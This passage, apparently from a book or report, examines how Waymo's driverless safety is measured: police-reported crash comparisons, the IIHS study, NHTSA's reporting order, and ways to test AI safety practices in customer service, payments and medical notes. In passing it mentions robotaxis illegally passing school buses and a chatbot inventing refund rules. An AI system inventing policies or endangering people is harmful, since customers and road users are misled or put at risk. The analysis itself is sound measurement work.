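Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. Its own researchers have moved on to studying police-reported crashes. An early study covering 7.1 million miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended this work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

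The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, while Waymo had to report even scrapes to the federal government. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash Waymo reported and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

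By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their crash rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The mix of cities hardly distorted the total, unlike the mix of high-volume and low-volume deployers in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes in total, so its cars had 67% fewer crashes than expected.

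A 68% fall in crashes is consistent with an 88% fall in property damage claims, because liability claims depend on who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes, a rate of 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are mainly to blame for half of their crashes, their rate is about 2 per million miles, and Waymo's is 90% lower.

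The 81% reduction in Waymo's rate of injury crashes needs a small correction because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars. If crashes of empty cars had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 74%.

Even 50 million miles is too few to judge rarer harms well. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, giving a rate ratio of 1.19 with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate we would expect only 1.1 over that distance, with a one in three chance of none. Over 200 million miles, we would expect about four.

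### The federal order on crash reports

These crash studies depend on reports required by a federal order. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies named in the order to report crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For partial automation, companies have to report only more serious crashes.

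| Version | Main requirements or changes |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Companies report any physical contact involving a self-driving system, and the most serious crashes within one day |
| 2023 | Some less serious crashes become due within five days, and NHTSA revises its definition of an "engaged" system |
| 2025 | Serious crashes are due within five days and others monthly; minor property damage mostly drops out; usually only one company reports each crash |

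*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the second set of changes to the order, and Mayer Brown (2025) describes the end of the one-day deadline. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report damage above $1,000, and smaller amounts if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order runs for three years from April 2025.

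The new threshold, which took effect in June 2025, makes the reports easier to compare with human crashes, but counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The number of reports will fall after the change even if the cars drive as before.

Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for distance or fleet size. After Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, the reports for 2021 to 2024 included 488 crashes for Waymo, 141 for its former rival Cruise and 53 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. Ranking the companies by these totals would make Waymo look the most dangerous of the three.

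Early mileage data from California suggest the opposite order, with Waymo crashing less often than Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless pilot had 14.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 58.6 for Cruise's pilot and 63.9 for its later driverless service. Human Uber drivers had 15.5. The fourfold difference between the companies is hard to dismiss, though the rates are rough because each had driven a million miles or less.

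No such comparison is possible for companies that keep their mileage private. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its monthly mileage, broken down by place and by whether a person supervised the car.

Detection bias is another problem, especially for partial automation. Some carmakers receive data from a car almost immediately when an airbag inflates, while others learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA warns that carmakers that receive this data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

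### Hazards that produce no claim

A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody produces neither an insurance claim nor a federal crash report. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company had fixed this behaviour. Waymo had changed its software, but reports of its cars illegally passing buses continued.

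Continuing reports don't by themselves prove that the fix failed. If Waymo's cars met three times as many stopped buses after the fix and passed the same number illegally, the rate per bus would have fallen by two-thirds. To judge the fix, regulators would need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus before and after it. Waymo's logs may well show this, but its insurance claims and total mileage don't.

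Claims data can also miss harm caused when self-driving cars interfere with emergency vehicles. The head of NHTSA said in July 2026 that there was a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the family may never learn the reason. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. These requirements could cover hazards that claims miss.

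### What made driving measurable

Safety is easier to measure in driving than in most uses of AI, for four reasons. Companies can measure miles exactly, even if most don't publish them. Crashes are hard to hide, because they leave damage and usually another person with a reason to complain. Human drivers do the same job on the same streets, which provides a baseline. And because insurance is compulsory, insurers record claims and exposure for nearly everyone, including people who would never volunteer for a study.

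These conditions were enough to judge Waymo as a whole, but not to show which of its practices matter. Waymo's cars have many sensors and remote staff who can advise them, and during the IIHS study they were not allowed on motorways without a human driver. Because every driverless car in the study followed that rule, comparing them could not show what it achieved.

Comparing one year with the next doesn't solve this. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a ratio of 0.67. With 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.38 to 1.19, so the underlying rate may not have fallen. If it did, changes in Waymo's software, its service areas and the traffic around its cars may all have contributed.

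Most questions about AI safety practices are like HLDI's question about emergency braking. A bank that wants to know what human approval adds to its payment agent can't learn this from a study showing that the agent makes fewer mistakes than clerks. Answering its question also takes a comparison group and a reliable record of who uses the practice.

Some uses of AI come fairly close. The ratings below are rough judgements.

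| Use | Exposure | Visibility of harm | Human baseline | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | Conversations, which the system logs | Good for a refused refund, poor for a false answer the customer believes | Employees who answer the same questions | Voluntary |
| Payment agents | Payments and their value | Good when a supplier goes unpaid, worse for a forged invoice | Clerks who pay the same suppliers | Voluntary |
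| Medical documentation | Patient visits | Poor, since an error can sit in a record for years | Notes that clinicians write themselves | Most doctors have malpractice cover |

Customer service is probably the best place to test a single practice. A company can randomly assign conversations to an agent with or without an extra check, then compare a sample of the answers with its written policies. This finds errors sooner than waiting for complaints or court rulings, and it removes much of the detection bias. For example, an airline could measure how often its chatbot invents refund rules that a court might order it to honour.

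Medical documentation comes closest to car insurance. AI tools now listen to a doctor's appointment and draft the note, which the doctor is supposed to correct. Suppose 0.2% of notes contain a dangerous error, such as a missing allergy, and a second automated check halves that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 23,500 notes with the second check and 23,500 without it. A large hospital system could produce that many in a few days, but if a reviewer needs five minutes to compare each note with the recording, checking all 47,000 would take about 3,900 hours.

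Malpractice claims could eventually show whether fewer bad notes also mean fewer injured patients. Insurers could prepare now by asking each doctor at renewal which documentation tool they use, when they started using it, and which checks are switched on. Better still, insurers could get this information from the tool's supplier, as HLDI gets its list of features from Mazda.
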